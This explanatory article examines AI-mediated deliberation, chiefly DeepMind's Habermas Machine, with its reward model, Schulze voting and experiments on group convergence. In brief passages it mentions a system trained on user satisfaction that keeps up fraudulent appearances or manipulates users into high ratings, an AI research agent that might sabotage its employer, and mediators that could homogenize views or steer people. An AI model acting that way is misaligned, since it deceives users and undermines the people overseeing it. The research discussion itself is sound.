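# Experiments in AI-mediated value deliberation as evidence about moral reflection

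## What would count as evidence of moral reflection

AI-mediated value deliberation uses language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to generate text, to help people work out what they value and what they can agree on. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Anyone who wants a system to act on human values has to decide which values to give it, and the obvious method is to ask people. Some research groups also use a language model as a mediator or interviewer and record what people come to endorse. Their experiments are small, but they bear on the idea that AI should follow the values people would hold after careful reflection, not simply the ones they report today. Philosophers and alignment researchers had mostly discussed this idea in the abstract.

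### Why reflected values

People's direct answers to questions about values are unreliable in ways that matter for training. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a call for experiments on the human side of alignment, gives several reasons. People answer quickly and with biases, such as favouring their own group. They may lack the necessary knowledge, as when judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice requires knowing both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more thought than any one person can give. The paper still assumes that these questions have right answers, and suggests defining alignment by the answers people would give without these limits.

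Training a system on people's present preferences is also a worry, because those preferences are a proxy, much like user satisfaction. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user satisfaction, which is easy to measure and usually goes along with real benefit. A system trained hard to maximize it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

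However, people may not have reflected values to discover. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* itself quotes the economist Robert Sugden's warning against picturing a perfectly rational agent trapped inside an error-prone human shell. If no such agent exists, removing a person's errors does not uncover their true values, and the result may depend on how the errors were removed. The choice of procedure therefore matters a great deal, and three bodies of work have shaped how people think about it.

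The oldest is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts from moral judgments they hold with some confidence, looks for principles that explain them, and revises either the judgments or the principles where they conflict, until the two agree. In the wide version, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains, the person also weighs rival principles and the arguments for them. Rawls did not assume that anyone would reach a final state or that only one exists, and the essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* also allows that philosophers can end up endorsing different ways of harmonizing the same materials.

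*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies this idea to a very powerful AI, proposing that it should act on "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown up further together. In the paper's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in a reasonable sense Fred wants box B. For humanity as a whole, Arbital's later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, limits the AI to matters on which most people's extrapolated wishes would predictably agree.

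Amplification and debate are attempts to get some of this reasoning out of real people with AI help. In amplification, as designed by Christiano and colleagues, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of an AI answer those, and the person combines the answers. The AI then learns to predict what the whole team would have said, and the cycle repeats. In debate, proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems argue for their answers in short turns, and a person judges which gave the most true and useful information. The paper's central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which it leaves to be tested by experiment.

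The first experiments on these methods did not involve moral questions or test whether assisted people think better about right and wrong. Christiano and colleagues note that combining subanswers usually involves value judgments as well as facts, but their five test tasks were computing puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written algorithm took the place of the person. The first debate experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) does not test moral thinking either. It lists research problems that still have to be solved before debate can support a compelling argument that a system is safe, and the system it considers is an AI research agent that might sabotage its employer's work.

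Language models that can hold a conversation made that test possible. The alignment researcher Jan Leike (2023) subtitled his proposal for bringing society's values into AI "Building towards Coherent Extrapolated Volition with language models". An afternoon session with volunteers falls far short of that goal, but it can still be a reflection procedure, meaning a defined process meant to take people from their present values to values they would hold after more information, argument and thought. Researchers need to check whether the session does this.

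### How one agreed sentence can come about

Two other processes produce results that look like reflection. Aggregation combines people's existing views into one result without improving anyone's reasoning. Homogenization reduces the variety of views or wording more than the reasons exchanged would explain.

In an invented example, five people, Amira, Ben, Carla, Dev and Ewa, discuss through an AI mediator whether a hospital should let relatives visit dying patients at any hour. Amira, Ben and Carla are in favour at first, while Dev and Ewa are against. At the end, all five accept the same sentence: "Relatives should be free to visit at any hour, as long as other patients can rest."

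Suppose first that they reflected. Dev objected because he pictured a shared ward, but dropped the objection when Ben, who works nights at the hospital, reported through the mediator that dying patients have single rooms. Ewa thought one rule should cover every patient until Carla pointed out that someone with two days to live cannot wait for visiting hours the way a recovering patient can. Amira had not thought about noise in the corridor and now wants the condition about rest. Someone in the group can explain why each half of the sentence is there.

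A group could also agree on a statement without anyone learning anything. Suppose three of five people want a hospital to admit visitors at night and two want quiet. The mediator merely aggregates their opinions by writing a sentence with one clause for each side, and all five accept it because it includes their own view. If they were asked in private the next morning whether the hospital should admit visitors at night, they would still split three to two.

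Or suppose Ewa really thought that the patient should decide, not the family or the hospital, and Dev's view had to do with how his father died. The mediator's draft leaves out both thoughts. It reads well, and it states a freedom followed by a condition, the balanced form this model gives to most topics. Dev and Ewa cannot quite say what is wrong with it, and when they write down their opinions again they borrow its words. The count the next morning is five to nil, but the agreement comes from homogenization, since no one gave either of them a reason to change their view.

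The final text is identical in all three cases, and people's ratings of it may well be too. Asking members privately the next morning identifies aggregation, since only in that case does the original split survive. Their answers don't distinguish reflection from homogenization, because both end at five to nil. Distinguishing those two requires knowing why Dev and Ewa changed their views. Real groups will also mix the three processes. One member may learn something, another may give in to fluent wording, and the text may be a compromise between the views of the rest. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of each process a system produces.

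Aggregation still has legitimate uses. Elections aggregate votes, and a town council may need only a text that most people can live with. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, describes common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Such common ground is useful, but it isn't evidence that anyone's values have improved.

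Homogenization is harder to defend, and there are reasons to expect it from language models in particular. Sorensen (2025) observes in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that most earlier alignment work treats human preferences as uniform. *Position* (2024), a roadmap to pluralistic alignment, points to evidence that standard alignment training might reduce the range of views in a model's answers. A mediator that offers a narrower range of views could also narrow the range among its users, though whether this happens is a separate empirical question.

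### Observable signs, and how each can mislead

People who are reflecting should take up information or reasons they did not have before, as Dev did with the single rooms. Researchers can test for this by asking participants, before and after, what they know and which considerations they take into account. Aggregation alone would not change either. But people also take up false claims and one-sided selections of information, and Dev would have changed his mind just as readily if Ben had been wrong about the rooms. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* makes a related point about debate, which could help a judge who is willing to correct a bias but make matters worse for one who enjoys having it confirmed.

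Another sign of moral reflection is that people can justify their judgments better. They should be able to answer objections they could not answer before, or connect a judgment to a principle they would apply elsewhere. But the justification a person gives may not be the reason they reached the judgment. In an example from Yudkowsky, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, then explains that Steve hurts other people and somebody must stop him. Language models make this problem worse because they can supply anyone with a fluent defence of almost any conclusion. Researchers who score justifications therefore have to check whether the reasoning is the participant's own or the model's.

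If people still endorse a change weeks later, away from the mediator and its wording, momentary pressure becomes a less likely explanation. The same idea appears in the story of the boxes, where the objection to handing Fred box A is that he would later wish he had chosen the other. But people stand by their mistakes for years, and a skilful manipulator would also produce lasting changes. A change that fades was not necessarily bad either, because people forget good arguments.

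Another check is to change the mediator. If the group's reasons are causing the changes in view, a different model or a competent human should lead a similar group to roughly the same changes. In the homogenized version of the hospital case, a model with other habits of phrasing would have written a different sentence, and Dev and Ewa would probably have borrowed that one. Agreement across mediators is limited evidence, however. Models trained on similar text may share a slant, and a simple headcount would give the same result under any mediator without improving anyone's reasoning.

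Finally, disagreement should remain where reasons do not settle it. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects people and cultures to still disagree about right and wrong at reflective equilibrium, and Yudkowsky wants his AI to leave options open where people's extrapolated wishes diverge. A procedure that brings every group to agreement on every question is suspect for that reason alone. But five people who ignored one another would also keep disagreeing, so persistent disagreement is not by itself evidence of moral reflection.

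Each sign can appear without reflection, but for different reasons, so the signs are more useful together. A tally of existing opinions doesn't depend on the mediator, but nobody learns from it. A persuasive AI mediator with an agenda might leave people with new beliefs and lasting changes, but the results would probably differ with another mediator. Evidence for reflection has to come from several signs in the same people, and most studies measure only one or two.

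The list omits convergence because it occurs in all three versions of the hospital case, so observing it cannot favour one of them. Convergence can also result from what the mediator is optimized for. The Knight essay warns that a mediator optimized for endorsement in very large groups might produce short, bland statements that say little of substance, and people would easily converge on those. Better thinking also sometimes increases disagreement. Had Ewa learned about the single rooms, she might have realized that she cared about who decides, not about noise, and that she disagreed with Amira on this more sharply than she had thought. That would have been progress, but a measure of group agreement would have counted it as failure. Even coherent extrapolated volition, which does depend on agreement, depends on agreement among people's extrapolated wishes and takes the strength of those wishes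 into account, so a muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent.

### Three systems and the evidence they offer

The Habermas Machine, a system of language models from Google DeepMind, drafts and revises statements for a small group to endorse. Moral graph elicitation uses a language model to interview people about what they value in a given situation, then asks them which values are wiser than others. Collective Constitutional AI turned votes by members of the public into a constitution, a list of principles that a language model learns to use when judging and revising its answers.

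The three experiments differ in how much reflection they attempt. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the Habermas Machine's original design deliberately prioritized aggregating opinions fairly over evaluating their substance. Moral graph elicitation is closer to the philosophical idea of reflection because it asks people which values are wiser, though their judging a value wiser does not show that it is. In all three, living people do at least part of the reflecting, whereas coherent extrapolated volition would have an AI predict it. That difference may matter in itself. Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* that language models cannot serve some functions of democracy even in principle. If they are right, correctly predicting what citizens would conclude is no substitute for citizens reaching that conclusion themselves.

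Controlled experiments compare an AI mediator with a human one, or with none, and can show that mediation changed ratings or opinions. Whether they can also show that the change was an improvement depends on what else the researchers measured. Elicitation studies record what people say they value and whether they recognize another value as an advance on their own, but without a comparison group they cannot show that the interview made anyone wiser. Training experiments can establish whether a model trained on the public's principles behaves differently, but they provide almost no evidence of how carefully the public arrived at those principles.

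Audits of outputs examine only the texts, across models, prompts and repeated runs. They are the best way to find a slant or a loss of variety, but a slanted text may not change its readers' views. Comparison with deliberation among people gives some idea of how much change informed argument normally produces. Deliberative Polls, which survey a random sample before and after balanced briefings and discussion, are especially useful for this. However, they take far more time and supply far more information than the AI experiments, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the AI. Field trials involve real decisions and participants who may have reasons to misstate their views. They can show whether a laboratory result holds outside the laboratory, but with much weaker control over what caused it.

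## How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

Google DeepMind designed the Habermas Machine to work as a caucus mediator, who hears each party privately and then proposes a text to all of them. The parties never have to meet, and in DeepMind's sessions they exchanged no messages. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* how the system takes in a small group's written opinions and returns a group statement, a short text meant to express their common ground. They named the system after Jürgen Habermas, the theorist who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree.

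### One question from start to finish

In the study, groups of UK residents, usually five to a group, considered questions online, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member first rated how far they agreed with the proposal, then had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words in private. The opinions averaged 65 words, and most people gave a reason as well as a position.

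The Habermas Machine turned these opinions into a handful of candidate statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), an outside description of the system, says there were four. Participants rated how strongly they endorsed each statement and how good its argument was, regardless of whether they agreed with its conclusion. They also ranked the statements and were then asked to criticize the winning one.

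Each person wrote a critique of the winning statement, again in private. For example, someone who supported voting at 16 only alongside civics lessons could complain that the statement had left out the lessons. The system then drafted revised statements from the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner. The group rated and ranked the new drafts, then chose between the first winner and the revised winner. Finally, participants answered a short survey about whether their views had changed.

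Each session covered three questions, which took about 15 minutes each. Participants then rated their agreement with all three proposals again. They knew that an algorithm had written the statements.

Each draft that participants see has already won a simulated election, in which a model predicts how the same people would vote on a longer list of drafts. The participants then vote to choose among these few winners.

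### The two models and their training

Both of the system's models began as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained to predict the next word of a text. The generative model, which writes the statements, has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The reward model, which predicts people's rankings, has 1.4 billion.

Tessler and colleagues trained the generative model by supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired output. Each example paired a question and a group's opinions (and sometimes critiques) with a statement that participants had rated as high quality. The examples came from earlier rounds of the same procedure, in which 2,473 people in 578 groups discussed 1,630 questions. Chinchilla had also drafted the questions. The researchers gave it 175 of their own as examples, had it generate 10,000, and kept about 5,500 after review.

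The reward model reads the question, one person's opinion and one candidate statement, and returns a number for how much that person should like the statement. After the critique round it reads the critique as well. It learned this from participants' rankings, which the researchers broke up into pairs: a ranking of four statements gives six pairs, each with a preferred statement and a rejected one. The Bradley-Terry formula connects the model's scores to these choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two statements for one person, the chance that the person prefers A is

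P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The predicted chance that a person prefers A depends only on the difference between the two scores. It is 50 percent when the scores are equal, 73 percent when A leads by one point and 88 percent when A leads by two. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person preferred A, the penalty is about 0.31 when the model scored A one point higher and about 1.31 when it scored A one point lower. In the second case, training pushes the scores towards the right order.

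DeepMind calls this a personalized reward model, but the same model is used for everyone, and its only information about a person is what they wrote. Two people who submitted the same paragraph would get the same predicted ranking. In the hospital example, Ewa's belief that the patient should decide would count only if she had written it down. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) worry about this in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute also published. They compare a reward model that misreads some people, such as those who write in non-standard English, to an election in which some voters get a confusing ballot.

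Tessler and colleagues compared their fine-tuned Chinchilla model with a prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer general-purpose model from DeepMind, and found evidence that Chinchilla did better. In a 2026 essay, they explain that the comparison concerned the reward model, and they credit its training on human preferences for this task. The finding is therefore about predicting what people will prefer, and does not show that Chinchilla writes better statements. It is also a poor guide to how a current model would do, since Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024.

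### The simulated election

The system samples sixteen candidates from the generative model for each statement it returns. The reward model scores every candidate for each member, and the system sorts each member's scores to get that member's predicted ranking. It then treats these rankings as ballots and counts them by the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time.

The hospital group can show how the count works. Suppose there are only three candidates. "Open" lets relatives visit at any hour, "Rest" lets them visit at any hour as long as other patients can rest, and "Fixed" ends visits at eight in the evening. The predicted rankings are:

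| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amira | Open | Rest | Fixed |
| Ben | Open | Rest | Fixed |
| Carla | Rest | Open | Fixed |
| Dev | Fixed | Rest | Open |
| Ewa | Fixed | Rest | Open |

Rest has the fewest first places, but it beats both Open and Fixed 3–2. Carla, Dev and Ewa rank it above Open, and Amira, Ben and Carla rank it above Fixed. *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems* (2026) includes a proof that a Condorcet winner, a candidate that wins all its pairings, is always the only Schulze winner, so the group would see Rest.

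Sometimes no candidate wins every pairing. Suppose Carla had ranked Fixed first, Open second and Rest third, and Dev and Ewa had both ranked Rest first, Fixed second and Open third. Open beats Rest 3–2, Rest beats Fixed 4–1, and Fixed beats Open 3–2, so the group's preferences form a cycle.

The Schulze method handles circles by comparing paths, which are chains of pairings that lead from one candidate to another. Each link is as strong as the number of voters behind it, and a path is as strong as its weakest link. One candidate finishes above another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back. Rest reaches Fixed directly with strength 4, while the best route from Fixed to Rest goes through Open and has strength 3, so Fixed is out. Open and Rest tie because the strongest path in each direction has strength 3, and a further rule is needed to break the tie.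 With five voters and three statements, a circle always leaves a tie, but larger elections have more room for paths of different strengths. In an example from *Axiomatic Tools*, candidate b beats candidate a directly with strength 4, but the path from a through c to b has links of 12 and 10, so a finishes ahead.

DeepMind chose the method mainly because of how it treats near-copies. Sixteen samples from one model are likely to include several versions of the same idea, which would distort the result under many counting rules. For example, if we count only first places in the table, Open and Fixed tie with two each. If we then add a rewording of Open that Ben ranks just above the original and everyone else ranks just below it, Open's two supporters are split. Nobody has changed their mind about visiting hours, but Fixed now wins with two first places.

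Near-copies can also help a statement. Suppose first place earns two points, second place one and third place none. Rest beats Open by 6 points to 5. Now suppose there is also a second rewording of Open, which everyone ranks just below the other two versions, and the points run from four down to zero. Open then beats Rest by 14 to 12, because Amira and Ben rank its copies between Open and Rest. Under this rule, a model could make a statement win by adding near-copies of it.

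Under the Schulze method, Rest still beats every version of Open 3–2, however many there are. Voting theorists call this property independence of clones. The Schulze method is also monotonic, which means that raising a candidate on someone's ballot never makes that candidate lose. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) names only one other well-established rule with both properties, Ranked Pairs.

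However, any counting rule can only choose among statements the model wrote. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 essay that the system had no special mechanism for varying the candidates beyond a check for exact repeats. If all sixteen drafts left the decision to the family or the hospital, Ewa's view would not be among the candidates. The election is also a simple form of aggregation.

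### The 2022 predecessor

Most of this design predates the Habermas Machine. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model to write sixteen candidate statements and a reward model to choose among them. They fine-tuned Chinchilla on statements with a mean quality rating of at least 6 out of 7. They ignored agreement ratings at this stage so that the candidates would keep a variety of stances and the reward model could select the candidate with the widest appeal.

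They made the final choice with a social welfare function, which combines everyone's predicted agreement into one number:

W = [ (1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

Here n is the number of people, uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, and α sets how heavily the rule penalises inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the average. As α grows, the result approaches the lowest individual score, the standard associated with Rawls. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the nth root of the product of the scores replaces it. Suppose one statement scores 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1 in a group of five, and another scores 5 with everyone. The first statement ranks higher by the average, 5.8 to 5, but the second ranks higher by the Rawlsian rule, 5 to 1. In the experiments, though, the choice of rule made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest rating.

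Bakker and colleagues also tested whether the statements depended on what the group had written or were just the kind of text most people like. For some statements, they left out one or two members' opinions without telling the group. Excluded members agreed with the resulting statements 0.47 points less than included members did on the seven-point scale, but rated the quality about the same. So the statements depended on the opinions the system received. The researchers did not know exactly why people preferred the system's statements, but thought better writing might be part of the reason.

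In a randomly chosen example from the paper, participants gave opinions on whether to lower speed limits. One said yes, because of pollution, tyre particles and road deaths. Another would leave the higher limits alone but reduce some of the lower ones and enforce them better, and a third thought the limits mainly fine. According to the model's statement, current limits were appropriate, enforcement around pedestrians should be stricter, and people needed more education about the effects of driving too fast, such as pollution, though nobody had asked for education. The statement included some of the reasons given by the participant who wanted lower limits but not their conclusion, with no explanation of why those reasons failed to support it.

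The 2024 version added the round of critiques and revisions and replaced the welfare function with rankings and the Schulze method. Tessler and colleagues explain in the 2026 essay that welfare functions require comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which is questionable, and that these functions may reward people who exaggerate. With rankings, if Dev puts a statement last, sounding angrier cannot lower it further.

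### Versions on newer models

Researchers have since tried parts of the design on newer models. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) includes a version built on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and varies the number of candidates from one to fifty. More candidates did not clearly improve egalitarian perplexity, which uses a language model's probabilities to estimate how poorly a statement fits the group's opinions. It averaged 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with fifty. This result is in tension with DeepMind's finding that the simulated election contributed most to high endorsement, but perplexity does not measure approval, and these figures involved no human ratings.

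Habermolt, a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for people who are not there, is a closer relative of the Habermas Machine. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Bakker, run the platform's own agents on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a group statement, and ranks all the proposals. The Schulze method then picks a winner. The agents' rankings replace the reward model's predictions, and the agents share the job of writing group statements, which the Habermas Machine gives to one model.

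The team compared this arrangement with nine others on ten deliberations, using two language models to judge which statement better represented each user. Habermolt's winning statement beat one written in a single model call in 62 percent of one judge's clear verdicts and 93 percent of the other's. The arrangement most like the Habermas Machine, in which one model call wrote fifteen candidates and the agents ranked them, beat the single-call statement in only 24 and 36 percent. This is weak evidence against the original design, because the version tested used a different counting rule and a prompt that asked for distinct policy directions, and no human judged the results. It does suggest that having agents rank a model's drafts doesn't guarantee a more representative statement than asking the model once.

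Low and colleagues also found that representative statements tended to be vague. Two judges rated how usable each statement would be for a policymaker on a five-point scale. They gave Habermolt's winners 2.2 and 1.5, and gave statements from a single model call with a prompt to be specific 3.9 and 2.9. Naming an actor or a deadline takes a position that some members will reject, so selecting for broad appeal may favor statements that omit such details.

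### What the training rewards and what the system lacks

The Habermas Machine maximizes predicted endorsement. Its reward model learns to predict which statements a person with a given opinion will rank higher, and its election selects the candidate statement that does best across the group. The generative model learns from quality ratings, which also come from participants. The training does not separately reward a statement for being true or for giving someone a better reason than they had before.

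Predicting what people will endorse is different from finding out what they would want if they knew the facts. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. A reward model given Fred's opinion should predict that he will endorse a statement giving him box A, and if he does, the prediction is correct. Fred would ask for box B only if somebody told him where the diamond is.

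Tessler and colleagues state that the Habermas Machine cannot check facts, keep a discussion on topic or moderate it, and that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. Citizens' assemblies usually hear experts before they deliberate, but DeepMind's sessions omitted this stage, even in a three-week online assembly. In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues suggest adding an AI assistant that supplies balanced information or helps people clarify their views beforehand, but warn that such help could lead users to predetermined conclusions.

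Participants cannot inform one another directly either. Five opinions of average length come to about 325 words, while the machine's statements averaged 126 words in the experiment that compared it with human mediators, so the model has to leave out much of what people write. In the hospital example, Ben reports that dying patients have single rooms, but Dev would learn this only if the model included it in the statement.

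Privacy may make people more candid, because nobody in the group can judge them, and it prevents a confident speaker from dominating the conversation. But Tessler and colleagues accept that caucus mediation gives up much of the trust, empathy and reciprocity that can grow when people talk face to face. Participants also can't ask each other questions. The critique round comes closest to a conversation, because each person has to respond to a text that draws on other people's views, but the critique goes to the model. If Dev wrote that he doubted the claim about single rooms, he would get back a new draft rather than an answer from Ben.

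## Controlled experiments with the Habermas Machine

Tessler and colleagues recruited 5,734 people in the UK for a series of experiments on whether the Habermas Machine, a mediator that works without conversation, helps people agree. Some experiments measured how much people liked its statements. Others measured whether people's own positions changed, which is more relevant to moral reflection.

### The comparison with human mediators

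People may give high ratings to any tidy summary of their views, so Tessler and colleagues compared the Habermas Machine with human mediators in 75 groups. According to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*, each group had six members, one of whom acted as mediator. The mediator read what the others had written and drafted a group statement, the Habermas Machine drafted another, and the other members judged both. Huxley's magazine article *Habermas's Machine* reports that there were 439 participants and that each group considered three questions.

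Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula that the system's reward model uses, this corresponds to a lead of about 0.24 points. The advantage is real but small. In their 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues base their case mainly on the system being quick, fair and easy to scale up, rather than on this advantage. It produced a statement in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

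Participants rated the AI's statements as more informative, clearer and less biased than the human-written ones. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* adds that they thought the AI better at presenting the majority's position, but saw no significant difference in how well the AI and human statements included the minority's. There is therefore little evidence that the AI's advantage came from including dissenting views that a human had overlooked. Clear writing and an accurate account of what most members think would be enough to explain it.

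How impressive this result is depends on the human mediators, who came from the same pool as the other participants. Tessler and colleagues trained them for the task and paid them by result, so they had some idea what to do and a reason to try, although an online explainer of the study, *Habermas Machine*, calls them untrained. But they were not professional mediators, and they could not question the parties, show them a draft and revise it, as a professional normally would. This comparison had no critique phase, so the human wrote one statement and never revised it. The AI's statement wasn't revised either, although the system chose it from a batch of drafts.

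The experiment therefore supports only the claim that the Habermas Machine writes a somewhat more popular first statement than a trained amateur does. It rules out the possibility that any competent summary would have pleased people just as much. How the system would compare with an experienced mediator who had an hour in a room with the participants is still unknown. *Computation and Deliberation*, a commentary on the study in Communications of the ACM, accepts the findings as statistically sound but criticizes the researchers for leaving out social and relational variables, which a good human mediator would be expected to influence.

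The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different doubt in a 2025 letter to *Science*. According to MINT Lab's summary, *Letter in Science (2025)*, their concern is that people may trust the system because they think it is objective, and may think so because they misunderstand design choices such as its ranking method or the tuning of its models. If so, participants could prefer AI statements partly because they believe the AI is neutral. Cohen and Kugelberg call for more research on this, and a natural experiment would be to vary what participants are told about who wrote each text.

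### Withholding the critiques

Participants approved of the revised statements more than the initial winning statements. But by then they had also spent several more minutes on the question and had each written a critique. People tend to value a result more when they have worked for it, which psychologists call effort justification. A group might prefer the revised statement for that reason even if the system had not used any of the critiques.

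Tessler and colleagues tested for effort justification by withholding the group's critiques from the system for some of the revised statements. Participants had done the same work whether or not the system received their critiques, so effort justification should have favored both kinds of statement equally. The statements based on the critiques did better. Like the 2022 experiment that left out some members' opinions, this one shows that the system uses what people write.

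These results don't show what kind of improvement the critiques brought. If Carla complains that the hospital statement leaves out patients with two days to live, and the revision mentions them, she will probably approve of it more, whether or not Dev learned anything from the new sentence. In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues report that the revised statements gave minority views more weight than the minority's size would warrant, as one would expect if the least satisfied members had the most to add.

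The revisions can also be slight. The explainer *Habermas Machine* describes one session, on whether voting should be compulsory, that compared the full system with versions lacking the fine-tuning, the simulated election or both. The full system's first statement won. It mainly opposed compulsion and suggested that the government spend money to raise turnout instead of using penalties, an idea no participant had proposed. The revised statements changed only minor details, and the winning one came from the fine-tuned model without the simulated election. One session can't show how large the edits are on average, but a preference for the revised text is compatible with very small ones.

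### Measuring changes of view

Participants rated their agreement with the original proposal before and after mediation. To see whether groups had become less divided, Tessler and colleagues used what can be called a group agreement index: the gap, in percentage points, between the shares of the group on the two sides of the question. If f members of a group of n are for the proposal and a are against it,

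index = 100 × |f − a| / n

A group that splits three to two has 60 percent on one side and 40 percent on the other, so it scores 20. A four-to-one group scores 80 minus 20, or 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. In the compulsory-voting session, four of the group's five members ended up against fining people who do not vote. If the fifth still favoured fines, the group's final score was 60.

After AI mediation the index rose by about 8 points on average. When one person in a group of five joins the majority, the index rises by 40 points, whether the group moves from three-to-two to four-to-one or from four-to-one to unanimous. An average rise of 8 points therefore equals roughly one net change of side for every five group discussions, or one person in 25, not 8 percent of people.

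"Net" matters here because two people may join the majority in one group while one person leaves it in another. The index also misses some movement. If someone in a three-to-two group crosses from the larger side to the smaller, the majority switches but the score stays at 20. Going from agreeing strongly to agreeing slightly doesn't affect the score at all. Moving from opposing the majority to the neutral midpoint raises it by 20, half as much as changing sides. An 8-point rise could therefore also come from two people in every five discussions becoming unsure, which for a study of reflection is quite different from people changing sides.

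In one cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent, which is consistent with an average gain of 8 points. If all the additional unanimous groups had started at four to one, each would have gained 40 points. Since they made up 15.8 percent of the groups, they alone would have raised the cohort's average by 6.3 points. If they had all started at three to two, they would have raised it by 12.6 points. Much of the convergence may therefore well have consisted of single holdouts joining four people who already agreed.

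This pattern would be worrying if the holdouts were just giving in. Participants worked in private, but a dissenter could still infer the majority view from a group statement that took one side. Evidence on this comes from participants' own accounts of changing their minds and from a control experiment in which people saw others' opinions without any mediation.

### Reading opinions without a mediator

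In the opinion-exposure experiment, participants wrote their opinions and rated one another's, but received no group statement. The index did not rise.

This is the most informative control in the study because it rules out several mundane explanations. People who answer the same question twice may drift towards the middle or the more popular answer, but this group would have done so too. Five minutes of writing might clarify anyone's thoughts, and these participants also wrote. Most importantly, they could see what others in their group believed more directly than people who read only a blended statement. If dissenters simply gave in once they learned they were outnumbered, this group should have converged at least as much as the others.

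However, the control condition lacked the critique phase as well as the mediator. The full procedure shows each person eight statements over two rounds, or about 1,000 words at average length, while four other people's opinions come to about 260. Participants with a mediator therefore probably read about four times as much on the question, and they had to respond to it in writing. Perhaps people become more willing to change their views after spending that long on a topic, and the mediator's ability to find common ground has little effect.

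The human-mediator experiment provides a partial answer because it had no critique phase either. In an exploratory analysis, which they had not planned as a test, Tessler and colleagues found that views also converged in rounds where the human's statement won. The explainer *Habermas Machine* reports that human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the AI did. Convergence therefore doesn't require writing a critique. Unlike the opinion-exposure rounds, these rounds included a text meant to represent the whole group's views.

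Two very different kinds of mediator produced similar convergence. Changing the mediator is one check on whether the group's own reasons cause the changes in view, and the similar results are also some evidence against the idea that people converge because a language model is unusually persuasive.

Two problems weaken this evidence. Participants judged the AI's statement and the human's side by side, so no round was free of the AI's influence, even when they preferred the human's statement. The rounds that a human won are also not a random sample. Humans may have won more often when opinions were easy to reconcile, and those groups might have converged under any mediator. A cleaner experiment would assign some groups a human mediator and others the AI, and show each group only its own mediator's statements.

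Researchers could also strengthen the control without a mediator by asking its members to criticize one another's opinions, so that they read and write as much as everyone else. They could also give these members a polished statement drafted for a different group. If people moved towards that text as readily as towards their own group's, the effect would come more from the polish than from what their fellow members had said. Until someone runs such tests, the fairest reading is that a shared statement brings people slightly closer together and that reading four short opinions does not, but it is not known why the statement has this effect.

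### The virtual citizens' assembly

Most participants in these experiments were a convenience sample. To find out whether the results held for a more representative group, Tessler and colleagues ran a citizens' assembly with 200 UK residents. The Sortition Foundation, which selects people by lottery for such assemblies, recruited members who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) describe the assembly in detail in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*.

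Every group took the same nine questions, three per session. They asked whether the UK should

- try to reduce the number of people in prison
- raise the minimum wage
- raise the retirement age from 66 to 68
- make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country
- apply to rejoin the European Union
- encourage more national pride
- provide free childcare from birth
- set a goal of carbon neutrality by 2050

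The ninth question was whether the internet has been good for humanity. The researchers chose all nine because earlier participants had rated them as important.

The main findings were consistent between the assembly and the earlier experiments, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. This means that, at least within the UK, convergence is not limited to the kind of people who sign up for online studies.

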